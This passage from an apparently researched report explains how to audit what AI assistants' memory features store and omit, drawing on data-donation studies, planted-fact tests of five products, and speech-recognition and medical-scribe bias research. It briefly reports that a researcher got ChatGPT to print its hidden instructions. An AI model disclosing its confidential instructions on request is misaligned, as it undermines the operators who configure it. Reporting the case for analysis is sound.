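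An export of Claude data may also leave out memories. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists conversations, account data and voice recordings among the contents of an export, but doesn't mention memory. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude* reports that an export in February 2026 included a separate memory file, but Anthropic has rebuilt the memory system since then. It is safer to open the memory entries in the settings, or to ask Claude to write them out word for word, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests. Zaman and Hoque also exported their own Gemini data and found no memory field in it.

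### Tracing an entry to its message

In February 2024, Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions and found that they described a tool called "bio". To save a fact, the model sent a message to this tool, and the text then appeared in the instructions for later chats. Exports kept a trace of each save. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used these traces to match memories with conversations:

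1. They searched the export for replies from the bio tool containing the words "model set context updated".
2. They followed each reply's "parent" field back to the message ChatGPT had sent to the tool, which is the memory itself.
3. They went back further, to the user's message just before it, which had prompted the save.

Anyone repeating this comparison should check every branch of a conversation. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation for a program that converts exports, explains that editing an earlier message splits the conversation into two branches. A program that follows only the current branch could miss a memory ChatGPT saved in the other.

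The method recovers the memories ChatGPT wrote, which may differ from those it still stores. The export includes entries the user later deleted, but it omits memories from deleted chats, even if ChatGPT still uses them. The two donation studies therefore describe what ChatGPT wrote to memory and can't show what later edits removed.

### Eighty users and 2,050 entries

Dash and colleagues drew their 80 users from InVivoGPT, a collection of 825,000 ChatGPT interactions donated by 300 people and described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Weber and Gummadi, 2026). To qualify, donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly all of the 80 lived in Europe or the United States. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

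Only 84 of these entries, or 4 percent, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". The researchers detected no request for the other 96 percent. Their search would have missed requests such as "from now on, call me Ana", so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher. But ChatGPT evidently made most of the decisions about what to save and what to leave out.

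The researchers then had GPT-4o label the entries that described a mental state, which made up 52 percent of all entries. An entry could have several labels. Of these entries, 73 percent recorded a desire, 16 percent an intention, 14 percent an emotion, 11 percent a belief, 7 percent knowledge and 7 percent a percept (how somebody experiences something). Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT stores lasting goals disproportionately more than passing feelings.

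ChatGPT may under-record emotions, but these percentages describe only the memories. To show under-recording, the researchers would also need to know how often users expressed emotions. Desires may be common in the conversations too, since people mostly turn to an assistant for help. The label for desires was also broad enough to include preferences, such as "User prefers short answers." Karnam and colleagues found that donors increasingly used ChatGPT for health and mental health and treated it as a companion, so the chats probably contained plenty of emotion, but nobody has linked those counts to the memories.

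The study's 2,050 memory entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 turns, where a turn is one message from the user and ChatGPT's reply. That is about 8.9 entries per 100 turns. The rate across all conversations would be lower, because the researchers counted turns only in conversations that produced a memory.

Garimella counted 12,112 memories in a larger collection from Rutgers University, and the version that Zaman and Hoque analyzed contains about 1.09 million user messages, which gives roughly 1.1 memories per hundred messages. Some of those messages probably date from before ChatGPT had a memory, or from times when users had switched it off, so the rate while memory was on was likely higher.

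*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* comes closest to counting omissions, in a part about protecting users. GPT-4o looked for personal data in the 20,921 messages that had not triggered a memory and found some in 12,784 of them, or 61 percent. Not all of these messages are gaps, because many may repeat something ChatGPT had already saved, and a lot of personal data is of no use later.

Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing, then had them write a memory for every message in a test set of about 13,600. To measure how much the simulated memories *Y* added to the real ones *X*, they used this formula:

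gain(*Y* given *X*) = 1 − average over *y* in *Y* of [the highest similarity between *y* and any *x* in *X*]

For each simulated memory, software finds the most similar real one and scores the match from 0 to 1. The gain, which measures how much the simulated memories add to the real ones, would be 0 if every match were perfect. It was about 0.46, while the real memories added only about 0.1 to the simulated ones. So the simulated memories captured most of what ChatGPT had stored and a good deal that it hadn't. The share with sensitive content was also higher, at 32 to 35 percent compared with 28 percent of real memories. Users clearly said far more that could have become a memory than ChatGPT saved. Judging how much of it belonged in the record requires the kind of list Samuels would have drawn up first, which the study didn't have.

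### Supported entries and missing ones

According to the study's abstract, 84 percent of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure measures grounding, not coverage, so it doesn't mean that the memories are 84 percent complete. An assistant that kept only one true sentence from three years of conversation would score 100 percent on grounding while leaving out almost everything.

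The 84 percent isn't a share of entries, either. For each memory, software calculated what fraction of its words also appeared in the user's history, and 84 percent is the average. The figure depends heavily on how much text the software searches:

| What the software compared each memory with | Average share of words found |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| That message and earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
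| The same, plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from all past conversations | 84% |

Dash and colleagues suggest that the rise occurs because earlier memories influence later ones. Some of the rise must also come from length, since a longer text contains more words of every kind. An earlier entry could also support a later one that makes the same mistake.

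In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o read each memory with the user's history and judged 77 percent of the entries to be stated outright or paraphrased. Another 14 percent were reasonable inferences, 5 percent had weak support and 4 percent had none. Some entries got low ratings because GPT-4o couldn't see files the user had uploaded. In other cases ChatGPT did overreach. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded "User likes Nirvana." The memories ChatGPT recorded were therefore mostly faithful to what people had said.

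### Counting a category on both sides

To see whether some kinds of information go missing more than others, an auditor has to count each kind in both the conversations and the stored memory. The representation ratio is a category's share of the memory divided by its share of the conversations. A ratio of 1 means the category is as prominent in the memory as it was in the conversations, and a ratio below 1 means it is less prominent.

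Suppose the architect's chats contain 100 facts that an auditor thinks worth keeping, and Claude's memory has 30 of them:

| Category | Facts in the chats | Facts in memory | Coverage | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 24 | 40% | 80% / 60% = 1.33 |
| Family | 25 | 3 | 12% | 10% / 25% = 0.40 |
| Leisure | 15 | 3 | 20% | 10% / 15% = 0.67 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1 |

When every entry matches one fact on the list, as in this example, the ratio is the category's coverage divided by the overall coverage. For work, that is 40 / 30, or 1.33, so work is over-represented even though Claude has lost 36 of the 60 facts about it. An assistant that forgot 99 percent of the facts in every category would have a perfect ratio of 1 in every row, so the auditor should always report coverage too.

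Small counts make the ratio unstable. If memory held one more fact about the architect's family, the ratio for family would rise from 0.40 to 0.52. A tilt towards work may also be expected, since Anthropic says it designed Claude's memory to focus on work-related topics. It warns people who import memories from another assistant that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

### Health in 179,057 conversations

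Zaman and Hoque, of Rutgers, published enough counts to calculate this ratio for real users. In February 2026, 1,057 people from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil donated their complete ChatGPT histories. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the user's messages in each of the 179,057 conversations. If it found personal health information, it assigned the conversation to one of seven categories. When several applied, it chose the one that posed the greatest privacy risk.

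The model found health information in 38,165 conversations, or 21.3 percent. It was then run on 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users and found health information in 2,899, or 41.1 percent. The study counts all the memories from a single conversation, joined together, as one entry.

| Category | Share of health conversations | Share of health memories | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
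| Symptoms and physical state | 16.02% | 4.31% | 0.27 |
| Stigmatized conditions | 8.13% | 4.66% | 0.57 |
| Diet, exercise and other habits | about 25.4% | 17.11% | 0.67 |
| Named clinics and doctors | 8.57% | 6.45% | 0.75 |
| Direct identifiers, such as patient numbers | 1.66% | 2.35% | 1.4 |
| Age, gender and occupation | about 39.6% | 62.26% | 1.6 |
| Living conditions that affect health | about 0.6% | 2.86% | about 5 |

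On these figures, symptoms were only about a quarter as prominent in the health memories as in the health conversations. Stigmatized conditions, which include mental and reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use, were a little over half as prominent. Age, gender and occupation became more prominent, so someone who asked about back pain would be more likely to find her age and job in the list than the pain.

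Zaman and Hoque's totals don't support their conclusion that ChatGPT's memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits". The model also scored each conversation and memory entry for risk from 1 to 5, and it gave a 4 or 5 to 3.62 percent of conversations and 3.63 percent of memory entries. Among those with health information, 17.1 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of memory entries scored 4 or 5. Direct identifiers were more prominent in memory, but that category contains only 68 memory entries.

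The paper's privacy concern holds whether or not ChatGPT favours risky facts, because even a single memory can be dangerous. One of the paper's examples, with the details changed to protect the user, gives a farmer's age, location and treatment for severe depression.

### How far to trust the ratios

The results depend on the baseline the auditor divides by. The table compares health memories with health conversations, but health made up almost twice as large a share of the memories as of the conversations, so using all the records as the baseline raises the ratios. Across all records, there were 3.9 memory entries for every 100 conversations. There were 2.0 symptom entries for every 100 symptom conversations, so the ratio for symptoms becomes 2.0 / 3.9, or 0.52. The ratio for stigmatized conditions rises to 1.1, which is no longer a shortfall.

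The classifier also contradicts itself. Only 1,291 memory entries scored above the lowest risk level, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health data. So at least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health" memories had the score for no health data, compared with about 1 percent of the health conversations. Many were probably plain entries such as "User is a 34-year-old teacher", filed under age and occupation although nobody had mentioned an illness. As an extreme case, the last column below assumes that all 1,608 were of this kind and removes them:

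| Category | Health records only | All records | Without the doubtful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Stigmatized conditions | 0.57 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Age, gender and occupation | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Symptoms are well below 1 in every column. The other two categories are above or below 1 depending on the calculation, so the data can't show whether ChatGPT under-recorded stigmatized conditions or over-recorded demographic facts.

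Even the result for symptoms could arise without ChatGPT treating symptoms differently, because the study compares long conversations with short notes. Suppose a user mentions her age, gender, job and sore knee, and the model files the conversation under symptoms, the riskiest of these categories. If ChatGPT then saved one of the four facts at random, the memory would go under age, gender or occupation three times out of four. In those cases the knee would be missing from her memory, but the ratio wouldn't show that ChatGPT left it out because it was a symptom. The exports linked each memory to its conversation, so researchers could have checked fact by fact, but the published results give only totals.

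Two people reviewed 200 of the model's classifications and found 94 percent correct. Most disagreements were over borderline cases involving symptoms and local clinics. This suggests the model classified the conversations reliably, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1,608 doubtful memories. The model also failed on some Nigerian languages, such as Hausa. Other software had replaced names and places with general labels before the model processed the text, which could have hidden some clinics and doctors.

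A bigger limitation is that both donation studies examined ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI has since replaced as the default. Even before the change, ChatGPT could also draw on past chats, but the studies counted only what the bio tool saved, so ChatGPT may have had access to symptoms missing from the list. The newer system may record more symptoms or drop them sooner, and nobody has published the ratio for it.

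Garimella's analysis adds detail but is not independent confirmation, because it appears to use the same data as the Rutgers health study. Both cover 766 users with memories. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, describes a collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, the same size as the donation Zaman and Hoque started with. Garimella had GPT-5 label the memories in a few hours for less than $10, and he warns that this first pass may contain errors.

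By his count, about 65 percent of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But 23 contained medical records, and one listed six drugs with their doses, so ChatGPT could save health details precisely, even if it left out most symptoms. Family details appeared in 3.7 percent of the memories, and identifying details about people other than the user in 5.8 percent. These figures have the same weakness as the 73 percent for desires, because there is no count of how often users talked about their families.

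Garimella found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6 percent of the memories. Zaman and Hoque, who searched the preceding message for phrases such as "save to memory" and allowed for misspellings, found them in 4.64 percent. Since the two analyses apparently cover the same people, most of this eightfold difference must come from method. Requests were rare by either count, but neither percentage is very reliable.

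### When what is missing differs from what remains

An auditor who has only a memory list may be able to infer what a user talks about, depending on why items are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

If a server fault deleted one memory in five regardless of content, the data would be missing completely at random. The list would be shorter, but memories about symptoms and jobs would each make up about the same share of it as before.

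Suppose instead that ChatGPT saved less from long conversations, and that people mostly mentioned symptoms in long ones. The list would then contain too few symptoms. But an auditor who knew the length of each conversation could correct for this by giving more weight to memories from long ones. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which is confusing because the gaps are random only after accounting for known factors such as length.

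In the third situation, software drops a remark because of its content, for example because symptoms sound temporary. The data are then missing not at random. Readers can't detect the problem from the list alone, and a longer list doesn't fix it. Suppose a user makes 100 remarks, 80 about work and 20 about symptoms, and the software saves half of the work remarks but only a tenth of the symptom remarks. The list has 40 entries about work and two about symptoms, so symptoms make up about 5 percent of the list but 20 percent of the user's remarks. If the company doubled both rates, the list would have 80 entries about work and four about symptoms, and symptoms would still make up about 5 percent.

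The Rutgers figures fit this third situation, but they also fit the sore knee example, where chance and a difference in length were a sufficient explanation. An auditor needs the conversations to tell which explanation is right. With them, the auditor can compare symptoms with other facts that users stated just as clearly, in messages of similar length. If the software still drops symptoms more often, their content is probably the reason.

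If an auditor knows that the software saves a tenth of symptoms, two stored symptoms suggest about 20 in the conversations. This corrects the total, but the auditor still won't know what the missing symptoms were, and they may differ in kind from the stored ones. One of Zaman and Hoque's examples, again with altered details, is a memory that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". If the software tends to keep a cough that lasts for weeks and skip a headache that lasts an afternoon, a doctor reading the list would wrongly conclude that the user is seldom ill and that her complaints are mostly chronic.

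Donated chats have these gaps too. People are probably more likely to delete a chat about an infection or an addiction than one about a spreadsheet, and some people with a lot to hide will never donate. Deleting a chat also removes the trace of its memories from the export, so the export contains fewer chats and fewer memories on that subject, and the ratio between them may change little. But if ChatGPT treats the most private conversations differently from the rest, donated data are poorly suited to detecting it. A user auditing her own account can at least remember which chats she deleted.

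## Testing live products with planted facts

Donated histories show what real people told ChatGPT, but not which details they wanted it to remember. An auditor can avoid this problem by inventing a user. Through a test account, the auditor tells the assistant invented details, called planted facts, to know what the account's record could contain. If a planted fact later seems to be missing, the auditor already knows when the assistant received it and in what words.

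### How the test works

The auditor opens a fresh account and works the facts into ordinary requests. For example, the auditor might ask for help with a birthday message and mention that it's for a cousin who teaches the oboe in Gdansk, without asking the assistant to remember the cousin. A few days later, the auditor reads the memory page, then starts a new chat and asks what the assistant remembers, and finally asks about each fact separately. The order matters because asking about "my cousin the oboe teacher" would repeat the fact to the assistant, which might then add it to the memory page.

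The planted facts should be unusual, because an assistant could correctly guess that a user speaks English and likes pizza. To catch guesses, the auditor asks the same questions from a control account, which has had similar conversations but never included the facts. Any correct answer there comes from luck or a hint in the question.

Systems differ greatly in how readily they make up answers. Gadzhiev and Kislov (2026), in *Synthius-Mem*, report that their company's memory system refused 99.6 percent of LoCoMo's questions about things the speakers never disclosed. None of the systems An tested declined more than 15 percent of such questions. An auditor needs the control account to find out which kind of system a product resembles.

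Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *MemAudit* on five memory systems, using 50 simulated users with 31 hidden facts each. The assistants completed nearly all the users' tasks even with no memory at all, so a helpful answer is poor evidence that a fact was stored. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from everything in memory, the average score was about 0.6 out of 1, and it was lower when they could see only the five entries that the system's own search returned. Preferences were fairly easy to recover and one-off experiences were hard, which is a reason to plant both.

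Ma and colleagues also checked the conversation before counting a missing fact as a memory failure. Sometimes the task gave the simulated user no reason to mention the fact, or the user never mentioned it.

### What five products kept and missed

Outside researchers began testing live products only recently. In April, the journalism magazine CJR (2026) described a few new papers as the first systematic look at how features such as memory work. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five products in June and July: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They also selected Meta AI and Perplexity, but both dropped long-term memory during the study.

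The researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes, from favourite food to credit score. They chose rare values and odd combinations, such as a young adult with an uncommon chronic illness, so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. A language model wrote roughly 13 conversations for each person, with typing errors, in which the person asked for help with tasks such as emails and budgets. In the ordinary version of the test, neither person asked the assistant to remember anything.

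The researchers then deleted the chats, which should have left only separately stored memories. They looked for each attribute on the memory page, in answers to general questions, and in answers to direct questions such as "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly." GPT-4.1 marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 99 percent of a sample of 500.

Jarin and colleagues were studying privacy, so they counted what the products kept. The last column of this table reverses their figures, and what it suggests about omissions is an inference:

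| Product | On the memory page | General question | Direct question | Found by any method | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 (80.7%) | 16 (19.3%) |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 (59.0%) | 34 (41.0%) |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 (39.8%) | 50 (60.2%) |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 (33.7%) | 55 (66.3%) |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 (31.3%) | 57 (68.7%) |

On average, the researchers failed to find 51 percent of the attributes. The large differences between ChatGPT and the last three products are probably real, but Gemini and Claude differ by only two attributes, which is too few to rank them.

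The kinds of facts missing also differed. The researchers found everything they had told ChatGPT about money, life events and preferences, but only 91 percent of the facts about health, 86 percent of those about family and 75 percent of those about location. Most of the 16 facts missing from ChatGPT must therefore have been identifiers, such as passport numbers, or demographic facts, such as gender. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had designed memory not to save passport numbers, so an auditor would expect some of these gaps.

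Claude kept all the financial attributes but no identifiers. Some of its 57 misses may also result from Anthropic's rules, since the attributes include religion, politics and many health conditions, which Claude now leaves out by default. Gemini kept none of the attributes the researchers classed as sensitive events, such as a divorce or a bankruptcy.

The number of misses is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers deleted the chats before testing, which removed material that an assistant might normally use. Gemini stops using deleted chats to personalize answers, so some of its 55 misses may only show that deletion works. An assistant might also have stored an attribute but declined to repeat it. The researchers did not count an answer as a disclosure if the assistant acknowledged knowing the user's birth date but didn't give the date.

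Other features of the test could make the products look more complete than they were. The researchers ran each test three times and used two people, yet the counts are out of 83, so an attribute apparently counted as stored if it turned up even once. The paper describes no control account, and rare values offer little protection against lucky guesses for an attribute such as gender, where one guess in two may be right. The conversations contained more than six attributes each on average, far more than most people would mention while asking for help with an email.

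The products have also changed since then. Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system on 10 July, in the middle of the study. ChatGPT's result may well describe its older list of saved memories, because the researchers used free accounts and cleared the memories with a button in the "saved memories" settings. OpenAI was only just starting to bring "dreaming" to free accounts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

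### Why an empty memory page proves little

On average, direct questions recovered 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages showed. ChatGPT's page listed 33 of the 83 attributes, while direct questions recovered 59. An auditor who read only the page would have reported 50 gaps, but at least 26 of those attributes were stored. Copilot's page showed none, although direct questions recovered 29. Gemini had no readable memory page in that test, so its zero for the page reflects a missing feature.

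OpenAI's help page also warns that the summary isn't a full list. Anthropic made a stronger promise when it introduced Claude's memory, telling users in a passage Willison quotes that in settings they could "see exactly what Claude remembers" from their conversations. In Jarin and colleagues' results, Claude's page and the direct questions each produced 21 attributes, a gap of zero, but all the methods together found 26. The five missing from the page came out only in answers, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

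For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't rely on an assistant's denial that it remembers something. Direct questions missed eight attributes that the researchers found by other means in ChatGPT, nine in Replika, four in Copilot and three in Gemini. The pages for Copilot and Gemini showed nothing, so these two assistants must have mentioned the missed attributes when asked generally what they remembered, but not when asked about each one by name.

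The same direct question can also succeed one time and fail the next. ChatGPT produced 71.1 percent of the attributes at least once when asked directly, but only 35.0 percent of its answers contained the requested attribute. For Claude the figures were 25.3 and 10.1 percent. Some of the gap may be because a product stored an attribute for one of the two people and not the other. Even so, a single denial leaves considerable doubt about whether the product has stored the attribute.

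A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose an auditor thinks a fact is as likely to be stored as not, and that a direct question brings out a stored fact half the time. An assistant that never guesses would deny knowing the fact in every case where it isn't stored, and in half the cases where it is. After one denial, the chance that the fact is stored is:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33

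After three denials in separate chats, it falls to 11 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is too optimistic if the search fails for the same reason each time, so the auditor should vary the wording as well as repeat the question. For example, "Which foods should I avoid?" may retrieve an allergy that "Do you remember my allergy?" doesn't.

### A test with 20 facts

Jarin and colleagues needed two months and software that typed the conversations for them. One person can run a smaller version with 20 facts, four in each of five categories. One fact from each might look like this:

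| Category | Planted fact | Request that brings it up | Later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A cousin teaches the oboe in Gdansk | Wording for a birthday card | What does my cousin do? |
| Health | The user is allergic to celery | A menu for a picnic | Which foods should I avoid? |
| Work | She repairs church organs | A polite reminder about an unpaid bill | What do I do for a living? |
| Past events | Her cellar flooded in March | A letter to an insurer | What happened at my home this spring? |
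| Preferences | She refuses to travel overnight | A route to Lisbon | How do I like to travel? |

The categories should match what the real user needs from the assistant, and none of the facts should be true of her. The test then goes as follows:

1. Open a test account and a control account on the same plan, in the same country and with the same app, if the provider's terms allow it. Turn memory on, leave custom instructions blank and connect no other services. Google introduces features gradually, so Notebookcheck advises Gemini users to check in the settings what is currently enabled. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use the name on the account, so that name can't be one of the facts.
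2. Write down all 20 facts before the first chat, with a note of what would count as finding each one.
3. Over about a week, hold ten conversations in the test account, each with two facts from different categories. State ten of the facts outright and mention the other ten in passing. Make the same requests in the control account without the facts, and save both sets of chats.
4. Wait two days, since memory updates can take time, then copy the memory page.
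5. In a new chat, ask "What do you remember about me?"
6. Ask about each fact in a separate chat on three different days, and put the same questions to the control account.
7. Mark each fact as found, changed or not found. For every fact not found, reread the saved chat to make sure it went in.

The direct questions alone take 120 short chats across the two accounts, and a user on a free plan may need several days to ask them because of usage limits. A ChatGPT user can ask them in temporary chats, set to use existing memories, so her questions don't change the record she is checking.

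The ten facts mentioned in passing matter most, because clearly stated facts can make a product's memory look better than it is. Each fact marked as changed needs a note of what was lost, even if it was only the word "might".

The memory page is worth copying again after a month. A fact that was there after two days but is missing after a month was lost in a later update, while one that never appeared on the page or in an answer probably wasn't saved at all. Even a month-long test is limited, because an account with three years of conversation may well have more gaps than one with ten short chats.

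Because the chats are still in place during the test, the assistant may answer a direct question by searching an old one, even if it never saved the fact as a memory. To learn what the product saved separately from the chats, the auditor can delete the chats at the end and ask again, as Jarin and colleagues did. The auditor needs to record those results in a separate column.

### How much 20 facts can show

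Suppose the auditor finds 14 of the 20 facts and can't find the other six. The missing share is 30 percent, but another 20 facts of the same kind might easily have given a different result. A Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate and works better with small samples than simpler formulas. With *p* as the missing share, *n* as the number of facts and *z* as 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

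[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.332 ± 0.187, so the product may lose anywhere from about 15 to 52 percent of facts. If the auditor had planted 100 facts and the product had lost 30, the interval would be 22 to 40 percent. Planting five times as many facts therefore makes the range a little less than half as wide.

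Results for a single category are much less precise. If two of the four facts about people are missing, the interval runs from 15 to 85 percent. If none is missing, it runs from zero to 49 percent, so even that result doesn't show that the product reliably remembers people.

Comparisons between kinds of facts need similar care. Suppose the six missing facts include one of the ten the user stated outright and five of the ten she mentioned in passing. Even if the software were equally likely to miss either kind, six misses would split at least this unevenly about 14 percent of the time. The auditor would have a good reason to plant more facts in passing, but not enough evidence to conclude that the software misses such facts more often.

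The control account allows a correction for guessing. Suppose all 14 successes came from answers to questions, and the control account got two of the same 20 questions right. If the test account guesses missing facts equally well, the stored share *s* satisfies:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1 = 0.7

This gives *s* = 0.67, so about 33 percent of the facts are missing instead of 30. The adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty from testing so few facts, but if the control account got eight right, the missing share would rise to half. Facts that appear on the test account's memory page don't need this correction.

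The interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the facts are lost independently. If the software skipped a whole conversation, both of its facts would disappear together and the true uncertainty would be greater. If all four health facts were in one chat, an auditor couldn't tell whether the product drops health facts or just skipped that conversation. The interval also doesn't account for the auditor's choice of facts. Someone who planted 20 passport numbers would get a very different result from someone who planted 20 hobbies.

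### What the companies' own tests measure

OpenAI scored the June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory on recall, preferences and timeliness. In the recall example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the right answer depends on which camera she owns. In a test of preferences, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. In a test of timeliness, a user who has returned from a trip might ask where to get takeaway food.

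All the scores improved. Recall rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The preference score rose from 31.4 percent in 2024 to 71.3 percent in 2026; razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives the 2025 figure as 55.3 percent. Timeliness rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

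The 82.8 percent for recall is close to the 80.7 percent that Jarin and colleagues found for ChatGPT, but the tests differed too much for either result to confirm the other. OpenAI tested paid plans and scored whether an answer used a fact properly. Jarin and colleagues used free accounts, deleted the chats, and counted an attribute if any method revealed it at least once. On a stricter measure, ChatGPT answered 35.0 percent of direct questions correctly.

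OpenAI's comparison of three generations is good evidence that the product improved on the kinds of request it tested. An auditor looking for gaps would also need ChatGPT's scores on the same questions with memory switched off, which the announcement doesn't give. Those scores matter most for preferences, because any list of ten dinner ideas may include a few vegetarian dishes by chance, and Ma and colleagues found that assistants could do nearly all the tasks in their study without memory. The announcement also omits the number of questions and any separate results for facts about health, work or family.

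Each test question begins with a fact that someone at OpenAI thought ChatGPT ought to use, so the tests also miss gaps that nobody there thought to check. A question about camera equipment can reveal that ChatGPT didn't store anything about the user's camera, but not that it left out her sister. Her overall score would look the same even if ChatGPT had stored nothing about her family.

Developers of memory software also tend to test recall. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores on LongMemEval range from 68 to 85 percent. It notes that the benchmark measures whether a system can return facts from the conversations it received, not whether it has captured how a person reasons.

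OpenAI could measure the gaps better than any outsider. It could plant thousands of facts in test accounts, inspect what the software stored, and publish the share missing in each category, along with a score for accounts that never received the facts. If 300 of 1,000 facts in a category were missing, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 27 to 33 percent, narrow enough to show whether ChatGPT's memory omits facts about relatives more often than facts about colleagues.

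## Checking which people are missing or described differently

A coverage figure for a whole record is an average, so it can hide large differences between people. An assistant may keep less about one user than about another who told it the same things. It may leave out people the user often talks about, or mention two people but describe one in much less detail. Each problem needs its own test, because a product can pass one test and fail another. For example, it might record a Nigerian user as fully as a Canadian one but leave out both users' mothers.

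Most of the evidence comes from studies of speech recognition, medical notes and experimental memory systems, so applying it to the memories of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is an inference.

### Users whom the software hears less accurately

When someone talks to an assistant, what it records depends on speech recognition. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites that result and another in which a large version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 89 percent on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version had an error rate of 30 percent after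 training on Patois recordings.

Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

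These are worst cases, since the researchers picked the hardest accent in each set. They also found that a newer system can be far worse than an older one for some speakers. On one set, the error rate for people with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with the newer system. So an auditor can't assume that an update helped everyone. The developers may not know either, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accents at all.

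Age seems to matter less, although the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tested software that writes speech as phonetic symbols, found small differences between age groups and larger ones between accents. Older studies cited by Metzger and colleagues found that recognition was worse for children and elderly people. An auditor would need separate recordings to test how well a system handles a stammer or slurred speech after a stroke, because results for accents don't measure that.

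A modest difference in word errors can cause a larger difference in stored facts. Suppose a fact depends on three words, as in "Marta lands Friday", and the software gets 5 percent of one user's words wrong and 15 percent of another's. If errors are independent, all three words are correct 86 percent of the time for the first user and 61 percent for the second. Real errors tend to cluster, and a language model can often recover a garbled word from its context, though unusual names are harder to recover.

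### Speaking more than one language

Research on AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, suggests what can happen when a conversation mixes languages. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had three medical students act out five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. The student playing the interpreter deliberately made 20 mistakes, ten in each direction. The researchers then gave two commercial scribes recordings that included both the original words and the interpreter's version.

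When the interpreter got the patient's words wrong, the mistake reached the note in eight of ten cases with one scribe and all ten with the other. For mistakes in the clinician's words, the figures were three and two. In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that she didn't hear well, the interpreter left it out, and one scribe wrote that she had "no other hearing problems". A false statement like this is worse than a gap because a reader has no reason to ask about it.

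The patient always spoke Spanish and the clinician English, so the test can't show whether the software favoured English or favoured doctors. The test was also small, and the products date from August 2025. But one of the scribes twice recovered what the patient had said, so it had access to at least some of the Spanish.

Everyday bilingual speech has had less attention. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of scribe evaluations, reports that most have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations. But in Singapore, patients and relatives routinely switch between English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, sometimes mid-sentence. The architect may also switch languages, dictating a message to her parents in Portuguese and adding an instruction to Claude in English. An auditor should plant some facts in each language and a few in sentences that use both.

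Donated ChatGPT histories are little help in finding users with thin records, because both studies excluded light users. Zaman and Hoque, for instance, dropped anyone who had sent ten messages or fewer. Only two of Dash and colleagues' 80 donors and one of Zaman and Hoque's 1,057 were 65 or over. Some donors in both studies had no saved memories, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT failed to remember them, because, as Zaman and Hoque suggest, they may have switched memory off.

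### People who survive only as a role

Memory systems build their records around the user, which affects whether and how they record other people. One prompt in *ETAMem* (2026) tells the model that extracts memories to look for "personal atomic facts" about the speaker. *AnchorMem* (2026) instructs its model to include what other people said or did if it affected the speaker or the speaker acknowledged it, and to begin every memory with the speaker's name. These instructions are sensible for a system meant to help one person, but a model following them may leave out facts about other people that don't involve the speaker.

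Here is how three invented remarks by the architect might turn into memory entries:

| What she said | Possible entry | What is left of the other person |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta has a job interview on the 14th, so I'm driving her." | User is unavailable on 14 November | Nothing |
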